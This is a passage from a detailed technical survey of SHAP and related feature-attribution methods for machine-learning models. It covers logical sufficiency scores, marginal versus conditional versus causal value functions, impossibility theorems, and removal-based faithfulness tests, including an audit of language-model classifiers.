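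The corrected scores also fail to distinguish the two banks that approve an applicant with a job and a guarantor. Each feature scores 1/2 at the bank that accepts either qualification and at the bank that requires both. The scores match because each bank's abductive explanations are the other's contrastive explanations, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* proves that a game based on either kind gives the same scores. The lists of abductive explanations do distinguish the banks, since "a job" and "a guarantor" are separate explanations at the first bank and form a single one at the second.

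### Which value function each method uses

The group has since built several tools and scores, which don't all have the same guarantee. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) presents a tool called nuSHAP, and *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* introduces two scores under the name AxFi.

| Method | What v(S) measures | Is the score zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant? |
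|---|---|---|
| Corrected SHAP scores | Whether S is sufficient over all inputs | Yes |
| sSHAP | Share of inputs matching the case on S that get the same prediction | No |
| nuSHAP | Whether S is sufficient within a sample of inputs | Only relative to the sample, before estimation error |
| AxFi | How many counterexamples S rules out | Yes |

sSHAP is a modification of the SHAP software that Létoffé and colleagues offer as a first step. It runs ordinary SHAP on a new target, which is 1 if an input gets the same prediction as the case and 0 if it doesn't. In Pliatsika's terms, it changes g and leaves the rest of the question alone. Létoffé and colleagues tried it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. They counted 43 mismatches in which SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and none for sSHAP.

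With this target, the honours student's exact scores would be 1/2, 0 and 0. But in Case B the output is already 0 or 1, so the new target only reverses the signs, and the job scores −0.125. Stating a better question therefore only partly meets the logical standard.

AxFi responds to a weakness of the two-payoff game, which treats all insufficient sets alike. One set may rule out nearly every input that would change the prediction while another rules out none, and both earn 0. AxFi instead counts these inputs, which the literature calls adversarial examples. For each contrastive explanation Y, let w(Y) be the number of adversarial examples that change exactly the features in Y, and let n be the number of contrastive explanations. The Shapley version then has a short formula:

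score of feature j = (1/n) × sum of w(Y) / |Y| over every Y that contains j

The Banzhaf version replaces |Y| with 2^(|Y| − 1). It comes from the Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, which averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions with equal weight. The two versions agree when every contrastive explanation has at most two features.

*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores* works through a classifier with three features, any two of which are sufficient for the prediction, so the two-payoff game would give each feature 1/3. One adversarial example changes features 1 and 2, four change 1 and 3, and two change 2 and 3. AxFi gives features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 5/6, 1/2 and 1. Feature 3 scores highest because fixing it rules out six of the seven adversarial examples, while fixing feature 2 rules out only three.

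Both versions give zero to irrelevant features and a positive score to relevant ones. The Shapley version also satisfies efficiency, but its scores sum to this new total (7/3 in the example) rather than to the model's output.

### What the counterexamples refute

A defender of SHAP can accept every calculation so far. If we know nothing else about the student, honours status lowers the expected number of activities from 17/12 to 1. If we already know that the field is sciences, honours status raises the expected number from 1/2 to 1. These changes cancel out across all orders, so the score of zero is their correct average. The same defence applies to the job's score in Case B.

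Marques-Silva and Huang object that there is a stronger claim in SHAP's own literature. They cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who read a score of zero as no contribution and a positive or negative score as meaning that the feature can contribute to changing the prediction. The college example shows that this reading is false, and the regression models show that restricting SHAP to smooth functions doesn't make it true.

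This doesn't show that the scores are wrong as averages. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a 2026 overview by the same group, goes further and calls for reassessing the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. That seems too broad. Studies that used the scores to identify what fixed an individual decision need checking, but this argument doesn't affect studies that used them to divide a difference from an average among features.

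### Inputs that never occur

Sufficiency is a demanding standard because a single exception anywhere in the input space rules it out, even if no such input could occur in reality. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone who has a guarantor, except people under ten who have a mortgage. It approves a 43-year-old with a guarantor and no mortgage. The guarantor alone isn't sufficient for this decision, because the model would refuse an eight-year-old with a guarantor and a mortgage. The abductive explanations are therefore "guarantor and aged 43" and "guarantor and no mortgage". The corrected scores are 2/3 for the guarantor and 1/6 each for age and mortgage. A third of the credit thus goes to features that matter only for applicants who could not exist. Standard SHAP would give age and mortgage zero, because nobody in the reference data is under ten.

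The exception is a real finding for an engineer who has to certify a model against every input, but a distraction for the applicant. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores* assumes that features are independent and acknowledges that real data often violate this assumption. It suggests writing the dependencies as constraints and using them to reduce the value function, but leaves this extension to future work.

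The group also proposes checking sufficiency over fewer inputs, either a sample or all the inputs close to the case. Explanations that consider only close inputs are called distance-restricted. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores* suggests these restrictions mainly to limit the number of contrastive explanations, which can grow exponentially with the number of features. The restrictions can also exclude remote and implausible inputs.

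Which features are relevant can then depend on the chosen distance. If only inputs that differ from the case in at most one feature count, all of them are approved in Case A. The approval is therefore guaranteed without holding any feature fixed, and neither the job nor the guarantor is relevant. If inputs may differ in two features, both are relevant. In Case B, the guarantor is the only relevant feature at either distance.

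### The cost of a guarantee

Exact corrected scores can be much harder to compute than exact SHAP scores. For d-DNNF circuits, a restricted type of logic circuit, algorithms can compute SHAP scores in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores for the same circuits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. It is NP-hard because one could use the scores to tell which features are relevant, and deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete.

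Decision trees are an easier case, because one can list all the contrastive explanations of a tree's prediction in polynomial time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, prove that several related tasks also take polynomial time for trees, including making a prediction when some inputs are missing. An earlier method for these tasks could take exponential time.

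The running times in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores* show how quickly the cost rises for other models. For a single decision tree trained on income data, AxFi took an average of 0.006 seconds. For boosted trees that classify vehicles, it took 493 seconds, while SHAP took 0.001, even though AxFi estimated its weights from 5,000 sampled inputs for each contrastive explanation and didn't count adversarial examples exactly. (SHAP took 26 seconds on the income tree, but only because its fast algorithm for trees didn't support the software that had trained this one.)

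Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé accept that checking sufficiency against the model itself is unlikely to scale to large models. They point to recent progress on distance-restricted explanations, but note that estimating Shapley values would require a very large number of such checks. nuSHAP therefore checks sufficiency only against a sample of rows. S counts as sufficient if no row in the sample matches the case on every feature in S but has a different prediction. Each check takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features. nuSHAP then estimates the scores from random orders of the features, with settings meant to keep the error within 0.0015 with a probability of 98.5 per cent.

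nuSHAP is fast enough to be practical. In tests where both tools used the same samples, nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds and SHAP took 281 on images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels as features. On a dataset with 85 features, the times were 1.7 and 28 seconds. SHAP was faster on several of the smaller datasets.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé also compared SHAP's and nuSHAP's rankings of the top five features, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 a perfect match. They report "essentially no correlation", which overstates their results. The average overlap was 0.0 for the digits and 0.05 for the dataset with 85 features, but 0.70 for a dataset with six features and 0.84 for one with four. They treat the differences as evidence that SHAP misleads. In doing so, they assume that nuSHAP's ranking is the correct one, although the two tools measure different things.

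nuSHAP's guarantee also changes when sufficiency is checked only on a sample. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé describe such explanations as accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. Suppose the bank in Case B records a unique application number that its model ignores, and the sample is the training data, one of the options they suggest. No other row has the applicant's number, so no row with that number has a different prediction, and the number counts as sufficient by itself. It would score 1/2, as much as the missing guarantor, whereas standard SHAP would give it zero.

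## Should an explanation follow the model or the data?

Standard SHAP gives the application number zero attribution because it draws values for absent features from all reference rows, whether or not those rows match the known features. If it instead averaged only over rows with the same application number, the only match would be the applicant's own row, and the number would receive part of the attribution for the refusal even though the bank's model ignores it. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about which rule is right. The choice also affects interaction terms and Oh's labels, which depend on the same value function.

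### Three ways to fill in an absent feature

Let S be the known features, R the rest, x the case and X a random case from the data. E stands for an average. The three main rules are:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

causal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Marginal replacement is the standard SHAP rule. It preserves the relationships among the absent features but breaks their relationships with the known ones. Conditional replacement averages only over cases that share the known values. Causal replacement uses the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which stands for setting a feature by intervention. The features it influences then change too, but its own causes don't. (The literature uses "interventional" for both the marginal and the causal rule, so the word alone doesn't identify the method.)

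*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the first two rules on a model with two features, x1 and x2. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 always equals x1. The model outputs x1 and does not use x2. For the input (1, 1), v is 0.5 when neither feature is known and 1 when both are, so the two features' attributions must add up to 0.5.

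| Method | v, only x1 known | v, only x2 known | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, if x1 causes x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if x2 causes x1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Asymmetric, x2 placed first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The methods differ in how they treat x1 when only x2 = 1 is known. The marginal rule still treats x1 as equally likely to be 0 or 1, while the conditional rule sets it to 1 because the two features always match. The asymmetric method in the last row uses the conditional rule but counts only the order in which x2 comes first.

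### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real features from the values entered into the model. A person's height and weight are related, but anyone can change the height entry without changing the weight entry. The entries cause the output, and an explanation of the model needs no other causal fact. Setting some entries by hand leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, so the causal formula reduces to the marginal one.

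On this view, the conditional score for x2 wrongly counts evidence as influence. We can infer x1 from seeing that x2 = 1, but entering a different x2 would never change the output. As in Case B, the null-player rule doesn't prevent such a score, because x2 does change v under conditional replacement.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition of v was wrong and that their marginal approximation was right. They warn other researchers against trying to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

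In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health-survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model didn't use body-mass index, but when the researchers added it to the list of features to explain, conditional SHAP values gave it some importance and the importance of the other features fell. Conditional scores therefore depend on which unused features an analyst lists. In the copied-feature example, a third identical column would cut each score from 0.25 to 0.17 without any change to the model.

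### The case for realistic inputs

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue instead for following the data. They treat v(S) as a prediction of the model's output from the known features alone, and the conditional average is the prediction that minimizes expected squared error. They warn that assuming independent features can produce very wrong explanations even for a linear model. One of their methods estimates the conditional average by giving more weight to reference rows whose known features resemble those of the case being explained.

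Both teams report experiments in which their own rule is more accurate, but each measured accuracy against its own definition, so the experiments cannot show which definition is better. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and treated the marginal formula for those models as the correct score, while Aas and colleagues treated the conditional values as the true ones.

A stronger argument against marginal replacement is that it can run the model on inputs that never occur. To compute v with only x2 known, for example, it must sometimes run the model on (0, 1). Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) point out in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that a hybrid census record might combine "never married" with "husband". If separate yes-or-no columns encode a category, a hybrid can belong to several categories at once. Pliatsika suggests preventing this by treating the columns as one feature. Training does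 not prepare a model for such inputs, but the scores still depend on its outputs for them.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) proposes restricting the calculation to the data manifold, the set of inputs consistent with the data. The resulting scores are conditional Shapley values, with learned models supplying the conditional averages. If n features depend almost entirely on d underlying factors, the data satisfy n − d equations. The copied-feature example has one such equation, x1 − x2 = 0, so adding any multiple of x1 − x2 to the model leaves its output unchanged for everyone in the data. One model produced this way is 10x1 − 9x2. Its marginal scores at (1, 1) are 5 and −4.5, while its conditional scores are still 0.25 and 0.25.

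A developer could use this freedom to hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero in the second version, but the manifold-restricted values were similar for both.

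Frye and colleagues also tested the rules on a problem with a known answer. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In a normal case, all the features lie near the same value, either 0 or 1. In the 1 per cent that are outliers, the first five features lie near the opposite value from the rest. A detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Marginal explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Manifold-restricted explanations failed far less often. The marginal calculation failed because hybrids of two normal cases often mix values near 0 with values near 1, and the detector flags these as outliers too.

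In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, such as the use of other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional values, averaged over the data. For a good model, conditional values thus indicate how well each feature predicts the outcome, whether or not the model uses it.

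The conditional average is hard to estimate because there may be few or no reference rows that match a case on many features. Frye and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to train a generative model to fill in plausible values for the absent features. The other is to train a model to predict v(S) directly, which is more stable but less flexible.

### Direct and indirect effects

Conditional replacement treats all correlations alike, whatever produced them. Suppose a bank's model reads only x1, which records whether an applicant has a payslip, while x2 records whether they have a job. A job produces a payslip, so it affects the decision indirectly. Now suppose x1 records whether they have a job and x2 whether they have a staff pass. Conditional scores are 0.25 for each feature in both cases, but causal scores give the staff pass zero because giving someone a pass wouldn't get them a job.

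*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) divides each step of the Shapley calculation into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in output when a feature takes its actual value and the distribution of the absent features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response to the intervention. In the payslip example, the payslip's 0.25 is all direct and the job's 0.25 is all indirect. Marginal values include only direct effects, so they give no credit to a root cause that affects the output only through other features.

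Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, when the temperature was about 13°C on both days. Marginal values attributed both predictions mostly to temperature, in nearly the same way. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal values reflected this by crediting both season and temperature, in different amounts on the two days.

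Their method doesn't need a complete causal graph. The user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order, for example the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. For each group, the user specifies whether the features are related because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. The calculation fills in an absent feature using the known features in earlier groups, and uses those in the same group only if they influence one another. The software in *shapr* (2025) computes causal values from this information.

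Asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge to choose the orders in which features join the coalition:

φᵢ = sum over all orders π of w(π) × (the change in v when i joins in order π)

The weights w(π) add up to 1. Standard SHAP gives every order the same weight, whereas the usual asymmetric version allows only orders in which known causes come before their effects. Its scores still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player rule, but not symmetry. *Asymmetric Shapley values* defends giving up symmetry with cases like the copied feature. If x2 fully determines x1, an analyst may want to give all the credit to x2 as the root cause, which produces the scores (0, 0.5).

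In the paper's census example, sex had a fairly small importance under the symmetric methods. It became the most important feature when age, sex, native country and race were placed before features such as education and marital status. Sex then received credit for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85 per cent accuracy. If occupation is a legitimate reason for a decision, an auditor can instead place it before sex, so that sex gets credit only for what it adds once occupation is known.

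Heskes and colleagues raise two objections to asymmetric values. First, asymmetric values with conditional replacement can't distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence. In the copied-feature example, both features score 0.25 in either situation, whereas causal values give (0.5, 0) for a common cause. Second, a causal link of zero strength can change the scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1. For a case with an output of 1, each feature scores 0.25. If the analyst declares that x1 comes before x2, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and 0.5, even though the data and the model are the same. Heskes and colleagues see a use for asymmetric values when the order of events in time is clear.

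### Exact causal values from a graph

Causal Shapley values are also called do-Shapley values. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes them exactly without evaluating every coalition. It uses the fact that some interventions make others redundant. If a job affects the decision only through the payslip, setting the job makes no difference once the payslip is set. The coalition of payslip and job then has the same value as the payslip alone, and the algorithm evaluates it only once.

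The algorithm sorts all coalitions into classes whose members have equal values, then computes each class's contribution to each score. Its running time is proportional to the number of classes, which ranges from d to 2^d for d features. In a chain of 20 features where each affects only the next and the last affects the outcome, the 1,048,575 non-empty coalitions fall into 20 classes. But if every feature affects the outcome directly, as when the outcome is the output of a model that uses all its features, no intervention makes another redundant and the algorithm saves no time. It therefore helps most with outcomes in the world, such as a patient's pain, or with models that use only a few of the listed features.

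Unlike the method of Heskes and colleagues, this method requires a complete causal graph, with an arrow for every direct effect and a mark wherever two variables share a hidden cause. It also needs a way to calculate the effect of each intervention, usually a causal model fitted to data. Hidden causes can make these effects impossible to calculate. Witter and colleagues describe two systems that generate identical data, but setting X changes Y in only one of them. They prove that if the data and graph determine the effect of setting each feature alone, they also determine every coalition's value, so analysts need to check only the single-feature effects. If those effects can't be determined, the analyst needs additional assumptions or variables.

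On graphs from 156 real datasets, the number of classes was often well below the maximum. But Witter and colleagues learned these graphs from the data and treated them as correct, so the tests show only that the arithmetic is exact. The researchers leave the effect of graph errors to future work. Such errors can change the scores substantially. For example, reversing one arrow in the copied-feature example changes them from (0.5, 0) to (0.25, 0.25).

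### Matching the rule to the purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on the analyst's purpose. They recommend the marginal rule, which is "true to the model", for explaining a particular model, and the conditional rule, which is "true to the data", for learning about the world through a model. The choice matters only when features depend on one another, and an analyst can avoid it by merging those features. Treating x1 and x2 as one feature gives a score of 0.5 under every rule, which may be all the reader needs.

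Marginal replacement suits an auditor who wants to know which inputs a model uses. The auditor can confirm the answer by changing one input, leaving the rest alone and running the model again. But as the census experiment showed, a marginal score of zero for sex doesn't rule out discrimination through other features. A nonzero conditional score doesn't prove discrimination either, because sex can receive some credit whenever the model uses a feature correlated with it, even a legitimate feature.

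Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test that trains a second model to predict a person's group from the Shapley values of the first model's decisions, rather than relying on the score for sex. If the second model does better than chance, the first treats the groups differently. In the copied-feature example, x1's marginal score is 0.5 when x2 is 1 and −0.5 when x2 is 0, so the second model would predict x2 perfectly, although x2's own score is always zero. To find out whether legitimate features account for a difference between groups, Ferrara proposes removing what those features explain and testing whether any association with the group remains.

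**Advising an applicant.** Chen and colleagues favour marginal replacement here too. They trained a model of loan defaults on Lending Club data, then set up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one. This result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model like theirs a feature's marginal score measures exactly what setting that feature to its average would do. The test also changed each feature separately, which people often can't do. If a bank's model reads only payslips, an unemployed applicant should still be told to find a job, because the job would change the payslips. Causal values can support that advice, provided there is evidence from experiments or follow-up data that changing one feature changes the other.

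**Scientific inference.** To compare conditional and marginal values for scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. But marginal values did about as well with a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Scientists may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation method.

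A model can predict well without having learned how the world works. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a neural network to forecast a simple chaotic system whose equations are known, and calculated the correct explanations from those equations. The network's forecasts explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in the test data, but its explanations could differ most from the correct ones where it forecast best.

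Most scientific questions have no known equations to check against. Conditional values can show that a feature helps to predict an outcome, but not that changing the feature would change the outcome. In the copied-feature example, no amount of data on x1 and x2 would reveal which one causes the other. A researcher would have to change one and see whether the other changes too, or know from another source which came first.

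## Does adding up to the prediction make an explanation faithful?

All five pairs of scores for the copied feature add up to 0.5, whether they credit x1, x2 or both. One could get a correct total by choosing every score but the last at random and setting the last to make up the difference. A correct total therefore doesn't establish faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches how the model behaves. Researchers have used proofs and experiments to find out how much people can learn about a model's behaviour from SHAP's scores.

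### An impossibility theorem

People often read a feature's score as a forecast of how the prediction would change if the feature changed. An applicant with a positive score for income may conclude that earning more would raise the prediction. A hospital may conclude from a score near zero that its model ignores a watermark on an X-ray. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined such conclusions mathematically. They asked what one can infer from an attribution about how the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its current value and the others stay fixed.

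Three small models show the difficulty. In each one, x1 is equally often 0 and 1 in the reference data.

| Model and input | SHAP value of x1 | Output if x1 changes to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × x1, at x1 = 1 | 0.125 | falls from 0.25 to 0 |
| Case A (OR at 1, 1) | 0.125 | stays at 1 |
| Case B (AND at 1, 0) | 0.125 | stays at 0 |

The theorem shows that such matches are not rare coincidences. It covers every attribution method that is complete (also called efficient) and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function and its own reference values. Standard SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

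The theorem also assumes that the feature can take many values and that some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can. The models in the table illustrate the theorem, but it does not apply to them because x1 has only two values.

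Suppose a user must decide from the scores whether the output rises or falls as income increases. Any rule for deciding has a specificity, here the probability of answering "rises" when the output does rise, and a sensitivity, the probability of answering "falls" when it does fall. Both refer to the model for which the rule works worst. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which is as good as the theorem allows. The same limit applies to other questions about nearby inputs, such as whether the output changes at all.

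The proof uses models that depend on a single feature. Completeness forces that feature's score to equal the output for the case minus the average output over the reference data. The slope at the case doesn't enter into it. One can therefore choose any behaviour near the case and bend the function elsewhere until the average produces the desired score. For example, take an applicant with an income of 3 and a single reference case with an income of 1:

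| Model | Output at 1 | Output at 3 | SHAP value of income | Effect of a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: rises steadily | 0 | 2 | 2 | output rises |
| Q: rises to 3 at an income of 2, then falls | 0 | 2 | 2 | output falls |
| R: falls to 1 at an income of 2, then rises | 2 | 2 | 0 | output rises |

P and Q respond to a raise in opposite ways despite having the same score, and P and R have different scores even though their outputs are identical at every income above 2.

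Adding interaction terms or labels doesn't solve this problem. These models use only income, so they have no interactions, and a full list of interaction terms would contain only the same score. Oh's method would label income "standalone" in both P and Q.

More exact computation doesn't help either. According to Sarpong and Commey, exact Shapley values and TreeSHAP satisfy the axioms of completeness and linearity, and the sampling method KernelSHAP does too as the number of samples approaches infinity. Conditional SHAP violates the theorem's version of linearity when features are correlated, since it gave x2 a score of 0.25 in a model that never used x2. But when features are independent, its scores equal those of standard SHAP, so the theorem still applies.

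### Trained models

A worst-case theorem does not show whether trained models behave badly in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues first checked a simple family of models, a × xⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve. For an input of 1 and a suitable baseline, the attribution score and the slope had different signs between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output changed. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the feature mattered. The gradient (the slope of the output at the case) and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables.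 On images, every method was close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence against SHAP itself, because the software approximated its scores by blocking out groups of pixels.

Such mistakes can affect medical decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. The values alone don't support that conclusion.

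### What the theorem leaves standing

SHAP still correctly measures what it is designed to measure. In models P and Q, the score of 2 is the difference between the applicant's output and the reference case's output. In a linear model, a reader who knows the feature's average can also use the score to work out how the output will change when the feature changes.

A user who wants to know whether small changes in a feature affect the output can query the model directly, trying random nearby values of the feature and checking whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. By their formula, five queries detect it with a probability of 92 per cent and never raise a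 false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would take roughly 20,000.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers all the models that a user thinks possible and that give the observed prediction. It defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the possible patterns of predictions on other cases. SHAP values fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, because requiring the trees to match the given SHAP values doesn't rule out any patterns. SHAP values are informative for trees of limited depth. Disclosing that a lender's trees are shallow therefore also lets a reader rule out more patterns from the same SHAP values.

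The kind of simplicity required depends on the method. Counterfactual explanations give the closest input with a different decision. Günther and colleagues show that limiting how fast the output can change makes these explanations informative. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still applies to SHAP under the same limit.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so no ranking can at once match each model, stay the same after retraining and place every feature above or below every other. "Complete" in their title refers to this last requirement, not to scores adding up to the prediction. They also mistakenly describe the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both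 properties, and the theorem concerns what a user can infer from such scores.

### Testing explanations by removing features

Most experimental tests of faithfulness remove features and measure the change in output. Suppose a model gives every applicant an approval probability of 0.1, adds 0.6 once for anyone with a job, a guarantor or both, and adds 0.2 for savings. An applicant with all three gets 0.9. With an applicant who has none of them as the baseline, SHAP gives 0.3 each to the job and the guarantor, and 0.2 to savings. A simpler method, leave-one-out, scores each feature by how much the output drops when that feature alone is removed. It gives 0 each to the job and the guarantor, and 0.2 to savings.

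A deletion test removes the features in order of importance:

| Features removed | Output, SHAP order | Output, leave-one-out order |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| one | 0.9 (job) | 0.7 (savings) |
| two | 0.3 (job, guarantor) | 0.7 (savings, job) |
| all three | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Researchers summarise such a test in several ways:

- **Deletion curve:** a plot of these outputs. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. With the width scaled to 1, the area is 0.57 for SHAP and 0.63 for leave-one-out.
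- **Insertion curve:** the reverse test, which starts with no features and adds the most important first. A larger area is better, and here SHAP has 0.63 and leave-one-out 0.57.
- **Comprehensiveness:** the average drop in output after removing the top few features. For the top one and the top two, the average is 0.3 for SHAP and 0.2 for leave-one-out.
- **Sufficiency:** the average drop when only the top few features remain, where a smaller drop is better. Unlike logical sufficiency, it says nothing about inputs outside the test. For the top one and the top two, SHAP has 0.2 and leave-one-out 0.3.

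SHAP does best on all four measures, but leave-one-out would have beaten it by 0.2 to 0 if the test had removed only one feature. The measures also use only the order of the attribution scores, so doubling every score would make the total wrong without changing the results. A good result therefore can't show that adding up to the prediction made the explanation faithful.

Perturbation-sensitivity tests change the input slightly and measure how much the explanation changes. An explanation method that gave every case the same scores would pass perfectly. Higgs and colleagues add that near a climate tipping point, a small change in the input can have a large effect, so an explanation that changes sharply may be right.

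The most direct tests use a known function or plant a rule in the model's instructions, so the researcher knows the correct explanation in advance. Oh tested the six labels this way. The weakness of such tests is that real models may not resemble the planted rules.

### Two faults in removal tests

Removing a feature can create an unrealistic input, as marginal replacement can, so the output may fall even if the feature matters little. Higgs and colleagues point out that physical laws link the variables in a weather model, so changing one alone can produce an impossible state. They suggest changing linked variables together.

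A removal test also favours explanations that remove features in the same way. Suppose the model outputs x1, and x2 is always an exact copy of x1. If the test replaces a removed feature with a value from a random row, removing x1 lowers the average output from 1 to 0.5 and removing x2 changes nothing. Only x1 matters on this test, which agrees with marginal SHAP values. If the test instead draws the replacement from rows that match the remaining feature, removing either feature alone changes nothing, because the other one reveals its value. The two features are then interchangeable, which agrees with conditional SHAP values. Each method passes the test that uses its own removal rule, so neither test can show which rule is better.

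### The audit of fast decision models

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, applied both removal tests and planted rules to typed decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. The features were the words of the input, and the tests removed a word by deleting it.

The audit compared leave-one-out with two versions of SHAP. KernelSHAP explained the probability p of the model's answer. A variant that Delaunay calls S1-SHAP explained the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which still change noticeably when p is already close to 1. Both used 512 coalitions per input. The 100 inputs were 60 sentence pairs and 40 artificial notes about emergency patients. For each pair, the model judged how one sentence related to the other.

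Across six decision models, both versions of SHAP were clearly more faithful than leave-one-out. LIME did about as well as SHAP and was slightly ahead on comprehensiveness for probabilities, although LIME's scores don't have to add up to the prediction. SHAP and LIME both test words in many combinations, whereas leave-one-out removes one word at a time. That difference explains the results better than whether the scores add up to the prediction.

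KernelSHAP had slightly higher comprehensiveness than S1-SHAP in all six models when the test measured probabilities, by 0.001 to 0.014, but S1-SHAP scored higher in all six, by about 1 per cent, when the test measured log-odds. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that the output scale can favour one method over another, as the removal rule can.

The audit also measured how well an additive explanation describes these models. For yes-or-no questions about the sentence pairs, the additive model fitted to the probabilities had a median weighted R² of 0.028, where 1 would be a perfect fit to the outputs for all the sampled coalitions. For log-odds it was 0.333. This poor fit is the audit's clearest evidence that scores can add up to the prediction and still describe a model poorly. Efficiency guarantees that the scores fit only the empty and the full coalition,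 not the ones in between.

One note described a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and the model put the probability of an emergency at 0.987. Deleting any single word changed the probability by less than 0.01, because the remaining signs of a stroke were enough to keep it high. Leave-one-out's top five words included "glasses" and "arrived", while S1-SHAP's top three were "droop", "slurred" and "sudden".

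Explanations that look right to people are not necessarily the most faithful. For the model that Delaunay studied most closely, leave-one-out nonetheless agreed best with human judgement. On the main question about the sentence pairs, human annotators had highlighted 59 per cent of its top words, compared with 57 per cent for both versions of SHAP.

Delaunay planted the rules by instructing the models to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained certain code words. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were code words, counting only cases where the model followed the rule.

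| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Both versions of SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Either of two code words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Any of three code words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Both of two code words | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

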